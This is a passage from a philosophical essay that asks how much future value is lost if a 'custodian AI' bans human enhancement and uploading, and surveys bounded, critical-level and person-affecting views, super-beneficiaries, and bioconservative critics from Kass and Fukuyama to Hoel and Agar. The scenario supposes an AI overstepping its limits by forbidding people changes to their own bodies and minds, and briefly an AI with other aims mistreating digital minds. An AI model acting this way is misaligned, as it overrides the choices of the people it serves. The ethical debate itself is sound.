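Bounded views set a limit on how much value there can be. If the limit applies to the whole universe, the estimated loss changes little. The universe is probably so large, and so full of other civilisations, that humanity can change its total value only slightly, and over such a small range value rises nearly in proportion to what humanity adds. The loss shrinks only if the limit applies to the difference humanity itself makes, and is low enough for us to get close to it. In an illustration by MacAskill and Moorhouse, a view of this kind puts the common-sense utopia at 0.8 of the value of the best feasible future, while an unbounded view puts it at 0.0001. On the first figure, making the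 population vastly larger could add at most a quarter to the value of the common-sense utopia.

Some bounded views would even favour the ban. If goods and bads have separate ceilings, a universe full of happy people quickly reaches the ceiling for goods, and after that only the amount of suffering can change its value. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a civilisation spread over 10^22 stars could lose half its achievable value by devoting one part in 10^22 of its resources to bad things, because that part amounts to a whole star system of misery. A small population under an AI that was good at preventing suffering might do better. MacAskill and Moorhouse find bounded views of this sort implausible, partly because a view concerned only with the difference humanity makes can rank one gamble above another that offers better odds of a good universe overall.

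On critical-level views, a life adds value only if its wellbeing exceeds some positive level. If that level is 10, a life at 12 adds 2 and a life at 8 subtracts 2, even though the person living it is glad to be alive. Uploaded people with long, rich lives would be well above the critical level, so the loss from the ban would be almost as large as on the total view. But Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, warn that economic pressure could lead to "obsolete" digital minds being frequently deleted and replaced by newer ones. On a critical-level view, a universe full of brief, mildly pleasant lives might be worse than an empty one, in which case a ban that prevented it would be a great benefit.

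Other views give each additional life less weight than the one before. A common objection is that this makes the value of a child born today depend on how many people have already lived, including people who died thousands of years ago and have no connection with her. Beckstead (2013), in a thesis on the importance of shaping the far future, argues against both these views and person-affecting views.

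The loss could be large even on person-affecting views. Nearly all of the 10^54 life-years would belong to people who don't exist yet, but some could belong to people alive now if the open future arrived in time. Shulman quotes this argument from Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance that people then alive would live to benefit from space settlement below about 1 per cent. Those who did might live for billions of subjective years with greatly expanded minds. A 1 per cent chance of a billion years is worth ten million years on average, whereas he estimated that sudden extinction would take about forty years from the average living person. On this arithmetic, the ban removes almost all the years of life that living people could expect, even if future generations count for nothing.

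Nearly all of that comes from uploading. In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen calculate that ending ageing alone would give people an average of about 770 years, because accidents and remaining illnesses would still kill them. A mind on a computer could run for far longer, but they add that the benefit depends on what matters in survival. If it is direct connections such as memory, an uploaded woman would have less reason to care about her future self the more of her present life it had forgotten. If an unbroken chain of such connections is enough, she could have reason to care about her future self for as long as the simulation ran. Shulman discusses what would follow if uploaded people could be copied. Unless dividing into copies is a kind of death, each copy might count as someone who already exists. The existing population could then grow to fill the universe, and a person-affecting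 view would support much the same choices as the total view.

### Figures that swamp everything else

With numbers this large, almost any chance of affecting the long-run future outweighs everything that happens now. Bostrom calculates that even on his lowest estimate of 10^16 lives, reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives. Suppose that under a ban on changing themselves, people could still settle the universe and live there in peace for as long as it stays habitable. According to the table, they should prefer a gamble with a one in 10^21 chance of the best open future and near-certain extinction otherwise. Many people will take this as proof that the calculation has gone wrong.

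MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that such a ranking seems fanatical, even for someone who would never take the gamble. It is hard to find a theory that avoids such rankings. In *How to neglect the long term*, Hayden Wilkinson considers people who would reject longtermism even if they had promising ways of helping vast numbers of future people. He proves that they must give up other principles that are very hard to abandon, and suspects that doing so is worse than accepting longtermism.

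Someone unsure which theory is right might average them. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a person who gives equal credence to three views, one of which values the common-sense utopia at 0.0001 and the other two at 0.8. The average is about 0.53, so this person would need slightly better than even odds of the best future before giving up a guaranteed common-sense utopia. This answer is much more moderate, but it assumes that all three views attach the same importance to the difference between extinction and the best feasible future. Under that assumption, astronomers' discovery in the 1920s that the universe was vastly larger than they had thought would have cut the influence of the unbounded view to less than a billionth of what it had been. That is absurd, because a bigger universe matters more on that view. The methods that MacAskill and Moorhouse find more plausible give the unbounded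 view more weight, so the huge numbers regain much of their influence.

Wilkinson thinks that the better way to resist longtermism is to dispute the facts. The most relevant one here is whether simulated brains would have experiences, which nobody knows. Gustafsson and Kosonen note that, if hedonism is true, an unconscious simulation would have no wellbeing. If we were sure that digital minds were worthless, the best open future would fall to 10^36 good present years in the table's terms, and most of the loss would disappear. But a small doubt is enough to restore the loss, because even a one-in-a-million chance that digital lives are as good as biological ones makes them worth 10^48 life-years on average, or 10^14 times as much as the biological population of the whole universe. A critic who distrusts tiny probabilities of huge benefits will reasonably distrust this reply too, but most people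 who doubt that computers can be conscious would put the chance well above one in a million.

### Super-beneficiaries and the AI's own minds

Digital minds might also be much better off than simulated humans. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that turns resources into wellbeing with superhuman efficiency. The idea comes from Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains so much from every sacrifice others make that utilitarians seem obliged to give it everything.

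Digital minds could become super-beneficiaries in several ways. The energy one person uses in a month might support ten of them for a year. They could think so fast that they experience thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Their pleasures could also be stronger than ours. Humans evolved to feel pains more intense than their pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves those chances nearly as much. An engineered mind could have pleasures as good as the worst human pains are bad. If wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, designers could create beings whose only desires are easy to satisfy, such as the desire that at least fourteen stars exist. If friendship, knowledge or achievement also count towards wellbeing, digital minds could have superhuman amounts of those.

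Shulman and Bostrom say that if creating good new lives is valuable, failing to create such beings would drastically reduce the value of the future and amount to an existential catastrophe. Agar argues instead that humans have a reason not to create them, because once they existed, they could have stronger claims than humans to almost everything.

The ban might not lose most of the future's value, because a custodian AI could create super-beneficiaries itself. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving humans 0.01 per cent and super-beneficiaries the rest. On the total view, the last arrangement is about 99.99 per cent as good as the second. They think humans might find it at least 90 per cent as good as having everything, since a ten-thousandth of such wealth would still be astronomical. It would probably appeal to humans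 less under the ban, because they couldn't spend the wealth on longer lives or better minds. But on the total view hardly any value would be lost, and a strict utilitarian would object more to the AI keeping humans at all than to its refusing to enhance them.

The AI wouldn't have to aim for the best future. If it used a billionth of the available computing power to run happy minds at the human level, they would have 10^45 years of life, a hundred billion times as many as biological humans could have across the whole reachable universe. Anyone who accepts the total view should therefore care much more about how the AI uses the stars than about whether it lets people alter their bodies. Shulman and Bostrom propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. Defenders of the total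 view would have to reject this principle to discount such minds for not being human. Bostrom also defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, which includes an AI built on Earth, so a universe full of its flourishing creations might not count as an existential catastrophe, even if no human ever changed.

An AI that looks after people but forbids them digital lives may not aim to create digital minds of its own. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that a society run by AIs could reach a near-best future if the AIs had worked out what was good and aimed to bring it about. They also think that the vast majority of ways to use resources have essentially no value, so an AI with other aims would be unlikely to produce much value by accident. It might even create minds and treat them badly. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the possibility that owning a being with moral status is wrong even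 if the being enjoys its work, and that deleting such beings is a serious harm.

Some moral views place special importance on human values and would count the future as a near-total loss however happy the AI's minds were. Person-affecting views also hold that creating happy minds does not make up for harm to living people. If a woman dies at ninety because the AI would not let her upload, the trillions of happy minds it has created around other stars do not make her better off.

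## The bioconservative case for staying human

Estimates that the ban would destroy nearly all of the future's value count every good year as a gain, whatever kind of being lives it. Bioconservatives think that value does not carry over so easily from human lives to the lives of other kinds of beings. They disagree about why, and their reasons support different parts of the ban. If people can flourish only in a recognisably human life, they lose little by having to stay human. If humanity is valuable in itself, or if equal rights depend on our being alike, the ban preserves something we should weigh against the losses. Other objections concern only what parents do to their children, so they give no reason to stop a woman of sixty from slowing her own ageing.

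Three of the best-known critics of enhancement served together on the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush. Leon Kass, a physician and philosopher, was its first chairman, and Michael Sandel and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama were members.

### Dignity and the given shape of a life

Kass holds that each kind of living thing has its own nature, and that ours deserves particular respect. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom 2005) quotes him as saying that turning a man into a cockroach would be dehumanising, and that trying to turn him into more than a man might be so as well. Kass thinks a good human life follows a course that nobody designed, in which people are born to particular parents, grow up, fall in love, raise children and eventually make way for them. In his view, much of what we value makes sense only within that sequence. If he is right,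 all humans share an interest in remaining human, whether or not they recognise it.

Kass also objects to the means of enhancement. In his essay *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls* (2003), he argues that people who improve themselves by study or training can understand how their efforts changed them, whereas a drug acts on them directly and leaves them passive. A man who gets over his shyness by talking to strangers learns about himself and other people. If he takes a pill instead, he may become just as confident without learning anything. Kass fears that a humanity with full technical control over its nature would become weak and drugged into contentment, like the people in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*.

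Bostrom answers that Huxley's characters are not posthuman. Their society has deliberately stunted most of them intellectually and emotionally, and ten controllers keep it from changing. He would defend people's freedom to modify themselves against any would-be controllers, whereas a custodian AI would do the opposite. The objection to drugs also applies much better to character than to the body. Nobody earns slow ageing through practice, so a drug that slowed ageing would not replace an achievement, and a student with a better memory would still have to study.

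Kass is well known for arguing against human cloning in an essay on the "wisdom of repugnance". The critic Adam Kirsch objects that many people once found homosexuality and interracial marriage repugnant. In The New Atlantis' *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, Charles Rubin replies that Kass never considered all repugnance wise. Kass thinks that a strong reaction, such as the one most people have to incest, is a reason to look for what might be wrong. That is a sensible defence, but it means that a ban has to rest on the reasons people find when they look, because repugnance cannot support one by itself.

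Transhumanists most often reply to Kass that human nature also includes much cruelty and disease. Bostrom says that nature's gifts are sometimes poisoned, and his examples include cancer, dementia, murder, rape, genocide and racism. If human nature deserves respect simply because it is ours, these seem to deserve it too. But if we may reject them, we are already judging human nature by some other standard, and we can ask whether a given enhancement meets that standard.

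Kass can accept the point about disease, since he has no objection to medicine, but the point about cruelty is harder for him to answer. Fukuyama gave perhaps the best answer in a 2004 article on transhumanism for *Foreign Policy*, where he argued that our good traits are bound up with our bad ones. People incapable of aggression could not defend themselves, for example, and people who never felt jealous would never feel love. Removing our worst traits might therefore accidentally remove some of our best. This is a good reason to be careful about altering emotions, but it is hard to think of a virtue that depends on forgetting names or losing muscle with age.

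The shape of a human life has changed before. Bostrom points out that we live about three times as long as people did in the Pleistocene, give birth in hospitals and know what stars are made of. A hunter-gatherer might already consider us posthuman, yet few of us think we have lost our dignity. Kass needs to explain why the next change of this size would ruin us when earlier ones did not.

### The Catholic Church on transhumanism

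The idea that human nature is a gift fits most naturally within religion. In 2026 the Catholic Church set out its objections to transhumanism at length, most fully in *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*. The International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican, published it with the approval of Pope Leo XIV. The theologians call the quest for immortality through technology "both naive and arrogant". They argue that transhumanism begins from resentment of life as it is and treats the body as faulty material. They compare it to Gnosticism, a group of ancient religious movements that hoped to free people from the body and the material world. They also say that dependence and vulnerability belong to every human life, and that even a disability can be an occasion for goodness, wisdom and beauty.

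The Commission accepts the desire to surpass oneself as part of human nature, and uses Dante's word *transumanar*, roughly "to pass beyond the human", for the fulfilment of that desire through union with God. It also grants that some improvements may be good, and asks how far people can go while still aiming at the good of the human being.

If Christianity is true, people under the ban can still have what matters most. They can love, pray and hope for resurrection, and five hundred more years of healthy life would be trivial beside eternity. This is the clearest case that almost nothing is lost, but it holds only if Christianity is true. It also gives Christians little reason to want the ban, since someone who lived to 300 could presumably receive God's grace throughout. The Commission even quotes Pope Paul VI as saying that people are truly human only if they are "the architects of their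 own progress", which they would not be under a custodian AI.

In May 2026, Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernandez (2026) presented Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* and quoted its statement that humanity, "magnificent and wounded", must not be "replaced or surpassed". Speaking at a Catholic university in Chiclayo, Peru, in November, Leo said that a limitation "is not a manufacturing defect" and called it the very condition of human grandeur (Stevenson, 2026, *Pope Leo slams trans, posthumanist ideology, urges followers to embrace life*). He also warned against confusing scientific progress with "a privilege reserved for millionaires seeking immortality" while whole peoples suffer poverty and oppression (O’Connell, 2026, *Pope Leo at Catholic university in Peru*). This last warning is about who gets the technology, so it would not apply if an AI offered longer lives to everyone for free.

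Some Catholics want a more ambitious answer. Delio (2026), in *Teilhard de Chardin points to what Pope Leo missed in 'Magnifica Humanitas'*, complains that the Pope tells people only to "remain" human in the encyclical, which she considers too small an answer for the Church's own tradition. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and scientist, thought humanity would eventually grow together into a single global mind.

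### Equal rights and "Factor X"

Fukuyama's main worry is political and does not depend on religion. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he asks what is left of a person once we set aside everything that varies between people, such as skin colour, looks, class, sex and talent. He calls the remainder Factor X, an essential human quality that entitles everyone who has it to a basic level of respect. He thinks it lies in how reason, language, moral choice and emotion come together in a whole human being, rather than in any one of them alone, and that this combination depends on the genetic nature typical of our species.

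Fukuyama argues that we owe each other equal rights because we all share Factor X. If technology altered human nature, he thinks, some people might have a different version of Factor X or lack it, and equal rights would lose their basis. Adapting a line of Thomas Jefferson's, he asks what would happen to political rights if we could breed some people with saddles on their backs and others with boots and spurs.

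In reply, Bostrom distinguishes dignity as moral status, which includes a right to basic respect, from dignity as a special excellence that some people have more of than others. He sees no reason why posthumans could not have both, and he does not think that giving them moral status would take any away from ordinary humans. Western societies have extended full status to men without property, to women and to people who are not white, and those who already had it did not lose it.

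The history is encouraging but doesn't quite answer Fukuyama, because women and poor men had the same basic capacities as the men who excluded them, whereas posthumans would be different. A better answer is that moral status might depend on reaching a threshold. John Rawls compared this to points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it however near they are to the centre. If people have equal rights because they can reason and care about justice well enough, a cleverer person does not have more rights, just as a professor has no more than a plumber. There could be a second, higher threshold that only posthumans would reach, but nobody has given a convincing account of what lies above it, and Fukuyama would have to explain why we should believe in it.

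Even if everyone deserved equal rights, enhanced people might not respect the rights of the unenhanced. The bioethicists George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi predicted that posthumans would probably see ordinary humans as savages, "fit for slavery or slaughter", and that ordinary humans might attack first. Bostrom answers that the tallest 90 per cent of people could already gang up on the shortest tenth, but that laws and institutions prevent such abuse. He also expects a continuous range of modified people rather than two hostile camps.

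Kornienko (2025), in *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature*, gives biological reasons to doubt that genetic enhancement would create a new species. Any two people differ at about 3 million DNA base pairs, and a human and a Neanderthal differ at about three times as many. She sets a lenient standard of 6 million differences for a new species and thinks genetic enhancement is very unlikely to reach even that. A separate species would also have to stop interbreeding with ours, which would take totalitarian control over who has children with whom. Her argument covers only genetic changes. An uploaded mind could differ from us much more and would not have children with us.

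Fukuyama's argument suggests that a ban may preserve something valuable, a society whose members are alike enough to accept each other as equals. The argument is strongest against changes that would make some people far more powerful than others, and weakest against slowing ageing for everybody, which would leave reason, language and emotion as they are.

### Keeping a good thing when a better one is on offer

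Bioconservatives can also defend humanity without claiming that it is better than the alternatives or that rights depend on it. In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen argues that when a valuable thing exists, we have a reason to keep it even if we could replace it with something more valuable. Suppose we could get a slightly better painting by destroying a good one. Cohen thinks we should be reluctant, because someone who would always make the swap cares about the amount of value in the world but not about the things that have it. People also value some things for personal reasons. Cohen had kept the same pencil eraser since he became a lecturer, and he would not have traded it for a perfect new one.

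The bias has limits. A large enough improvement can justify a loss, and Cohen did not think injustice deserved protection for being old. But humanity seems to be the kind of thing he thought worth conserving. It has its own forms of love, humour and music, which might disappear if posthumans gradually took our place. We could regret that even if the posthumans had something better.

Cohen's view may also help people who fail the reversal test. The philosopher Jacob Nebel argued in 2015 that a preference for the status quo can be rational if it reflects a reason to keep valuable things that already exist. This defence works better for a cathedral or a friendship, which is clearly a valuable thing, than for the average level of human intelligence, which is much less clearly one.

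Humanity can survive without everyone remaining human. A language survives as long as enough people speak it, and if too many speakers are giving it up, we can support those who keep it without forbidding the others to learn English. A world with a billion unmodified humans and a billion posthumans would still contain human love and human music.

Individual people are also valuable things that already exist, which is more awkward for bioconservatives. Cohen's argument implies that a grandchild cannot replace a grandmother, even if the grandchild will have a slightly better life. Ageing destroys people, so a conservative like Cohen has a strong reason to want them to live longer. But his view also gives people a reason to refuse uploading if it would destroy the original and leave a copy.

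### Hoel's longtermism for humans

In *How to Prevent the Coming Inhuman Future*, Hoel accepts longtermism but thinks most longtermists have overlooked the most obvious goal, keeping humanity human. He thinks this goal should be as central to longtermism as preventing extinction, and that it does not derive from any other longtermist goal. He would not consider a galaxy full of flourishing beings a success if we could not recognise them as human.

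One of his two reasons is that humanness has moral value over and above happiness. The people of *Brave New World* are happy, but their lives are bad because they lack human relationships and ways of living. He also describes the plaster casts of the dead at Pompeii, some holding hands or sheltering their children. The city's graffiti, election posters and signs warning visitors about the dog show how much its people were like us, and he thinks this is why their deaths move us.

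Sympathy tends to follow similarity, as Hoel says, but sympathy isn't always a good guide to value. People have often felt little for foreigners whose customs seemed strange, and they were wrong to. The example from Huxley is better, though it shows only that happiness is not enough. Posthumans might have the close relationships and difficult work that Huxley's characters lack.

Hoel's other reason is that we cannot judge inhuman futures at all. He asks what the murder of one individual would mean to a planet-wide mind, or what it would mean to murder a digital mind that can copy itself without limit. He says applying our ethics to such beings would be as absurd as applying it to lions. As people change, our judgments about them become less certain and eventually stop applying.

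Hoel's comparison with lions supports his case less than it seems to. We don't blame a lion for killing a zebra, but we can tell that a lion with an infected wound is badly off. Similarly, we might not know how a planet-wide mind ought to behave and still know that suffering would be bad for it. Hoel also calls several inhuman futures horrors, which he could not know if we had no way of judging them. He could better argue that we should not stake everything on a future we cannot evaluate, which is a reasonable policy for a civilisation about to do something irreversible. But if we cannot evaluate that future, we might also be unable to rank it against one in which these technologies are barred.

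Hoel proposes the Shakespeare test for deciding which futures count as human. The test is whether a future civilisation still has something in common with what Shakespeare wrote about, and whether its members could still appreciate his plays. Hoel would be horrified if parents, children, lovers and enemies had changed so much that Shakespeare had nothing to say about them.

Suppose that people lived to 150 in good health, remembered twice as much as we do and rarely became depressed. They would still have families, rivals and ambitions, so they would easily pass Hoel's test of whether Shakespeare remains relevant to them. *King Lear* might make even more sense to them, since children could wait a century for their inheritance. Hoel himself says that humans who had eliminated disease or even death could probably still find Shakespeare relevant, and notes that many characters in *A Midsummer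 Night's Dream* are immortal. By his own test, then, the ban forbids many changes that would leave us human.

Hoel is much more worried about children whose parents choose their genes. He starts from a rule in evolutionary biology that a gene for helping others can spread when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is how closely related the helper is to those who benefit, *b* is the benefit to them and *c* is the cost to the helper. Some biologists add a term for the benefit to the whole group, *B*<sub>e</sub>, which makes the condition *rb* + *B*<sub>e</sub> > *c*. Hoel argues that parents designing a child would not want it to bear the cost and would ignore the benefit to the group. He thinks they would choose intelligence over empathy and athleticism over bravery, and produce gifted people who regarded everyone else, including Shakespeare, as Neanderthals. This is possible, but he gives no evidence that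 parents would choose this way, and many parents badly want their children to be kind.

The planet-wide mind is a harder case. Hoel takes the idea seriously because patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of their brains sometimes behaved as if they had two streams of consciousness. If cutting a connection can divide one mind into two, he reasons, a strong enough connection between two people's brains might merge them into one. Joining everyone this way could amount to "the murder of billions", leaving only a husk of each person.

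The two halves of the Shakespeare test give different results for a mind formed by merging billions of people. It would have no parents, lovers or enemies, so its life would not resemble the plays. But it might remember every performance of *Hamlet* and understand the play better than any critic. The merger seems wrong because those people would cease to exist as individuals, which we can object to without mentioning Shakespeare. The objection would no longer apply if people could join for an afternoon and come back unharmed.

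Parts of Shakespeare's world ought to become obsolete. It would be no loss if audiences could no longer understand why Juliet's father threatens to throw her out for refusing to marry Paris, or why Shylock's neighbours spit on him. Hoel accepts that a human future will contain racism, nationalism and perhaps another holocaust, but he prefers it anyway because he thinks nothing better than humans will come along. Someone who thinks people could become less inclined to massacre each other and still keep their humour and love affairs has no reason to accept those evils as the price of staying human.

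### Objections to designing children

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues that people need to see themselves as in charge of their own lives and as the equals of everyone else, and that choosing a child's genes can undermine both. A daughter whose parents pushed her to play the violin can argue with them, rebel and give it up. If they selected her genes for musical talent, she cannot reject their choice in the same way, and they have made a decision about her that she could never make about them. Habermas allows treatment for serious disease because we can safely assume that the child would consent.

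Bostrom answers that a person whose genes were chosen for her has as much choice as if chance had picked them, and perhaps more, since health, intelligence and self-control open up more paths than they close. He recalls that predictions in the 1970s that children conceived by IVF would suffer severe psychological harm when they found out proved entirely false. He also argues that if playing Mozart during pregnancy made children more musical, nobody would ban it for fear of how the children might feel about it later.

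These answers work well against the worry that designed children will feel oppressed, but less well against the claim that the relationship is unequal, which could be true even if the children were happy. Bostrom's reply to the philosopher Hans Jonas is more useful here. Jonas feared that genetic engineers would hold later generations in bondage to the dead, and Bostrom points out that those generations would have better technology and could undo changes they disliked. But they could do so only if adults were free to modify themselves, so Habermas's objection is weaker if adult enhancement is allowed.

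Sandel objects to the attitude of the parents more than to the effect on the child. In *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), he argues that parents should love their children as gifts, without trying to control how they will turn out. He thinks having children teaches humility because we cannot choose the kind we want. He also expects responsibility to become oppressive. A coach who today can blame a basketball player for standing in the wrong place might one day blame him for being too short.

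Some of this has already begun. *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) describes 2025 advertisements in the New York subway in which the embryo-screening company Nucleus Genomics urged people to "have your best baby". Prospective parents who see them may wonder whether they are doing everything they should when facing decisions that no earlier generation had to make.

Sandel's argument about solidarity is more original. People who buy health insurance share their risks partly because nobody knows who will fall ill. He thinks successful people are also more willing to help others if they see their own talents as luck. If they thought they or their parents had chosen those talents, they might feel they owed nothing to those who had less. A ban on enhancement would protect this solidarity only in part. With accurate genetic prediction, people would know who was likely to fall ill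 even if nobody could change their genes, and the healthy might then leave the insurance pool. People can also help others simply because those others need help.

The philosopher Frances Kamm has questioned whether parents who enhance a child must want mastery. They may just want the child to have a good life, as they do when they choose a school. She adds that even if the desire for mastery is a fault in a person, it need not make their actions wrong, just as a vain surgeon may still be right to operate.

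Sandel also criticises adults who use technology to perfect themselves, but his argument about parental love does not apply to them. Habermas's argument does not apply to them either, since an adult who decides to slow her ageing or improve her memory is acting as the author of her own life. Someone persuaded only by the arguments about children could accept a much narrower ban, which protected embryos from enhancement and let people decide for themselves when they grew up. People would still have to do without any enhancement that required changing every cell in the body because, as Kornienko explains, only editing at the very start of an embryo's development can do that. Gene therapy after birth reaches only some cells.

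## The moderate view that some enhancement is enough

In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which raises abilities to levels that humans can already reach or nearly reach, but rejects radical enhancement, which raises them far beyond those levels. He disagrees with transhumanists about how far enhancement should go, and the method matters much less to him. McBain (2014) explains in *Review of "Truly Human Enhancement"* that Agar sees no moral difference in principle between changing a child's genes and changing her surroundings.

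### Two ideals of enhancement

Agar compares two ways of judging what an enhancement is worth to the person who has it. Under the objective ideal, which he attributes to the transhumanists Ray Kurzweil and Max More, more capacity is always better. The gains may shrink, so that the first 400 extra years of life add more than the next 400, but they never turn into losses. Under the anthropocentric ideal, we judge enhancements by human standards, and a larger one can be worth less than a smaller one. *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014) gives the example of a person who might gain from an extra 100 IQ points but be worse off with an extra 500.

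The value can fall because a capacity brings two kinds of good, a distinction Agar takes from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. Prize money is an external good of chess, since a player could get money in other ways. Thinking through an endgame is an internal good, available only by playing. Agar believes that external goods keep growing as a capacity grows, but that internal goods grow up to a point and then decline. He counts both kinds of good, so he doesn't consider either ideal simply wrong.

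Radical enhancement can leave someone better off even if it reduces the internal goods she gets. Suppose a moderately enhanced scientist gets 15 from the work itself and 20 from what her discoveries bring her, while a radically enhanced one gets 5 and 60. The radically enhanced scientist is better off, by 65 to 35. Agar therefore also needs to argue that people can get the external goods without radical enhancement. If machines made the discoveries and gave everyone benefits worth 60, the moderately enhanced scientist would have 75 and the other would still have 65. A custodian AI could do this, so Agar's case is stronger in the barred future than today, provided the AI shares its discoveries.

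### The enhanced marathon

In 2008 Haile Gebrselassie won the Berlin marathon in 2 hours, 3 minutes and 59 seconds, and people began to argue about when somebody would break two hours. Agar expects us to find a race between runners with respirocytes less exciting than Berlin. Respirocytes are hypothetical robots, a thousandth of a millimetre wide, that would carry oxygen in place of haemoglobin and let people sprint for a quarter of an hour or more. An ordinary marathon would no longer test such runners, so they might race over 262 miles instead, which would take more than ten hours even at twice Gebrselassie's average speed.

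His explanation is that we value achievements we can imagine from the inside with reasonable accuracy. He calls this kind of imagining veridical engagement. He draws on simulation theory in psychology, which holds that we understand other people by running something like their mental processes in our own heads. A weekend runner knows a little of what Gebrselassie went through in the last few miles. Club chess players can follow Garry Kasparov's reasoning in his notes on his games, but no one can think like Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997 and could assess 200 million positions a second.

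The philosopher John Danaher discussed Agar's book on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, and raises two objections in *Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* (2014). First, Agar seems to explain what interests people, which is a fact about psychology, without showing that it determines what is good for them. Second, Danaher can easily imagine the enhanced marathon by combining sprinting with running for a very long time. He suspects that a very long life would be just as easy to imagine.

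The argument also rests on how the race looks to spectators. The enhanced runner can still engage with her own race, and so can her friends if they have respirocytes too. Most people cannot imagine what it is like to prove a hard theorem, but nobody thinks mathematicians are worse off for that. Agar grants that superhuman people might find their new abilities thrilling, so his point has to be that we have reason to hold on to the goods we care about now. Davies (2016), in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, notes that this is close to Cohen's defence of existing valuable things, and doubts that either cognitive enhancement or anti-ageing treatment would alienate people from their present values as badly as Agar predicts.

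Agar has a separate moral worry about radical cognitive enhancement. If a person and a cat are trapped in a burning building, we should save the person. He fears that sufficiently enhanced beings would have a higher moral status than ours, so everyone would have to save them before us. A review of his *Truly Human Enhancement* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* replies that beings with better moral judgment might conclude that humans treat animals badly, and treat us better than we treat cats.

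### Flourishing as one's own kind of being

In an essay in *Love's Knowledge* (1990), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum discusses the scene in the *Odyssey* where the goddess Calypso offers Odysseus immortality and he chooses to go home to his ageing wife. Nussbaum argues that much of what we admire in people depends on their limits, since a god who cannot die, for example, has little opportunity to be brave. She still wants people to transcend ordinary human life from within, by becoming more perceptive and generous than most of us are. She calls this transcending "by descent", and suspects that anyone who pursued it seriously would have little time for any other kind of transcendence.

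People under the ban could pursue excellence within human limits as far as they liked. But Nussbaum's argument supports having some limits without showing that the present ones are in the right place. Someone who expected to live for 300 years could still be killed tomorrow, and would risk more than we do by running into a burning house.

Other philosophers in the tradition of Aristotle defend the view that Bostrom rejected in the case of the clover, that what counts as flourishing depends on the kind of creature. Philippa Foot argued in *Natural Goodness* (2001) that an owl needs to see in the dark because of how owls live. An owl that cannot read isn't missing anything, and on this view perhaps a human who cannot live to 500 isn't either. Jeff McMahan's "superchimp" is a difficult case for such accounts. It is a chimpanzee that gains nearly human intelligence through gene therapy and later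 loses it. By the standards of its species it is healthy and normal again, yet it seems to have suffered a terrible loss. A defender can answer that only an animal that has had such a mind can lose it, and that people who had never been enhanced would be like ordinary chimpanzees. That may be right, but then the individual's history matters as well as its species.

Nussbaum also lists the capabilities she thinks a just society must secure for everyone. The philosopher Owen Goldin thinks her approach could support an account of human nature that sets limits on transforming it, without relying on repugnance as Kass does. Blackford draws the opposite lesson from her list in IEET's *We Can Flourish as More than Human*. The things he takes from Nussbaum include play, friendship, planning one's own life and being separate from other people. A woman with a better memory or a longer life could have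 all of these. A mind formed by merging billions of people would lose the separateness and probably the friendship, so the list counts against some posthuman futures.

### An earlier hominid's version of the argument

Bostrom and Ord's tribe of *Australopithecus* could not foresee poetry, and a thoughtful *Homo erectus* in the same position could have argued much as Agar does. It could have said that its companions all knew the satisfaction of chipping a good hand axe, and that descendants who could compose symphonies might stop caring about axes. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* critic makes the same objection by imagining someone in the eighteenth century who foresees modern computers. That person could have condemned computers for taking human calculation far past its natural range, and worried that they would make Descartes's mathematical genius worthless. A passage in *Philosophy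 through Science Fiction Stories* similarly describes us as primates with weak minds who hoot at each other in slow language.

Agar can accept the comparison, because he is asking what is good for people given what they value now, and *Homo erectus* may have had no reason, given what they valued, to want our lives. But then we can learn very little from his argument about how much value a permanent ban would forfeit. A ban imposed on *Homo erectus* would have prevented everything we care about in human history, even if it deprived none of them of anything they wanted.

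Agar's definition of moderate enhancement has another problem, because what humans can "currently" reach would change as people were enhanced. As with Bostrom and Ord's repeated poisonings, small steps could add up, taking people far beyond anyone alive today. If each generation were only slightly more capable than the last, parents and children could always understand each other's achievements, and his worry about losing touch with one's values would give no generation a strong reason to stop.

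### Whether 2010 would have been good enough for ever

In January 2024 a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, H.F., asked why people could not just accept the human condition as it was in 2010. In the future H.F. proposed, humans remain the dominant species for more than 10,000 years but never build or use advanced AI, upload their minds, or extend their lives beyond the modest gains of modern medicine, and everyone dies within about a century of being born.

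One commenter answered that such a world would not be terrible, leaving aside the suffering of farmed and wild animals, but that a world with transhumanist technology would be much better. Another wrote, "I think dying is bad." H.F. agreed, but thought that attempts to escape mortality would probably cause more death than they prevented, because they encourage people to build things that could kill everybody. H.F. would rather accept the certain collapse of civilisation than a chance of extinction above 5 per cent. A commenter who disagreed noted that the world of 2010 already had nuclear weapons, and asked how many nuclear wars it was supposed to survive.

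Neither argument about danger counts for much once a custodian AI keeps the peace. H.F.'s remaining argument is that being biological, mortal and Earthbound is essential to being human. The Earthbound requirement is plainly too strict, since astronauts are still human in orbit.

H.F. also argued that smaller populations are better because they contain less suffering. A commenter tested this by offering a choice between an empty world and an everlasting utopia, perfect except for one mild headache lasting a second. H.F. first chose the empty world, then admitted that the utopia was more attractive but still thought the empty world was the more rational choice. Someone who reasons this way should also prefer an empty world to the world of 2010, so the argument does not support staying human.

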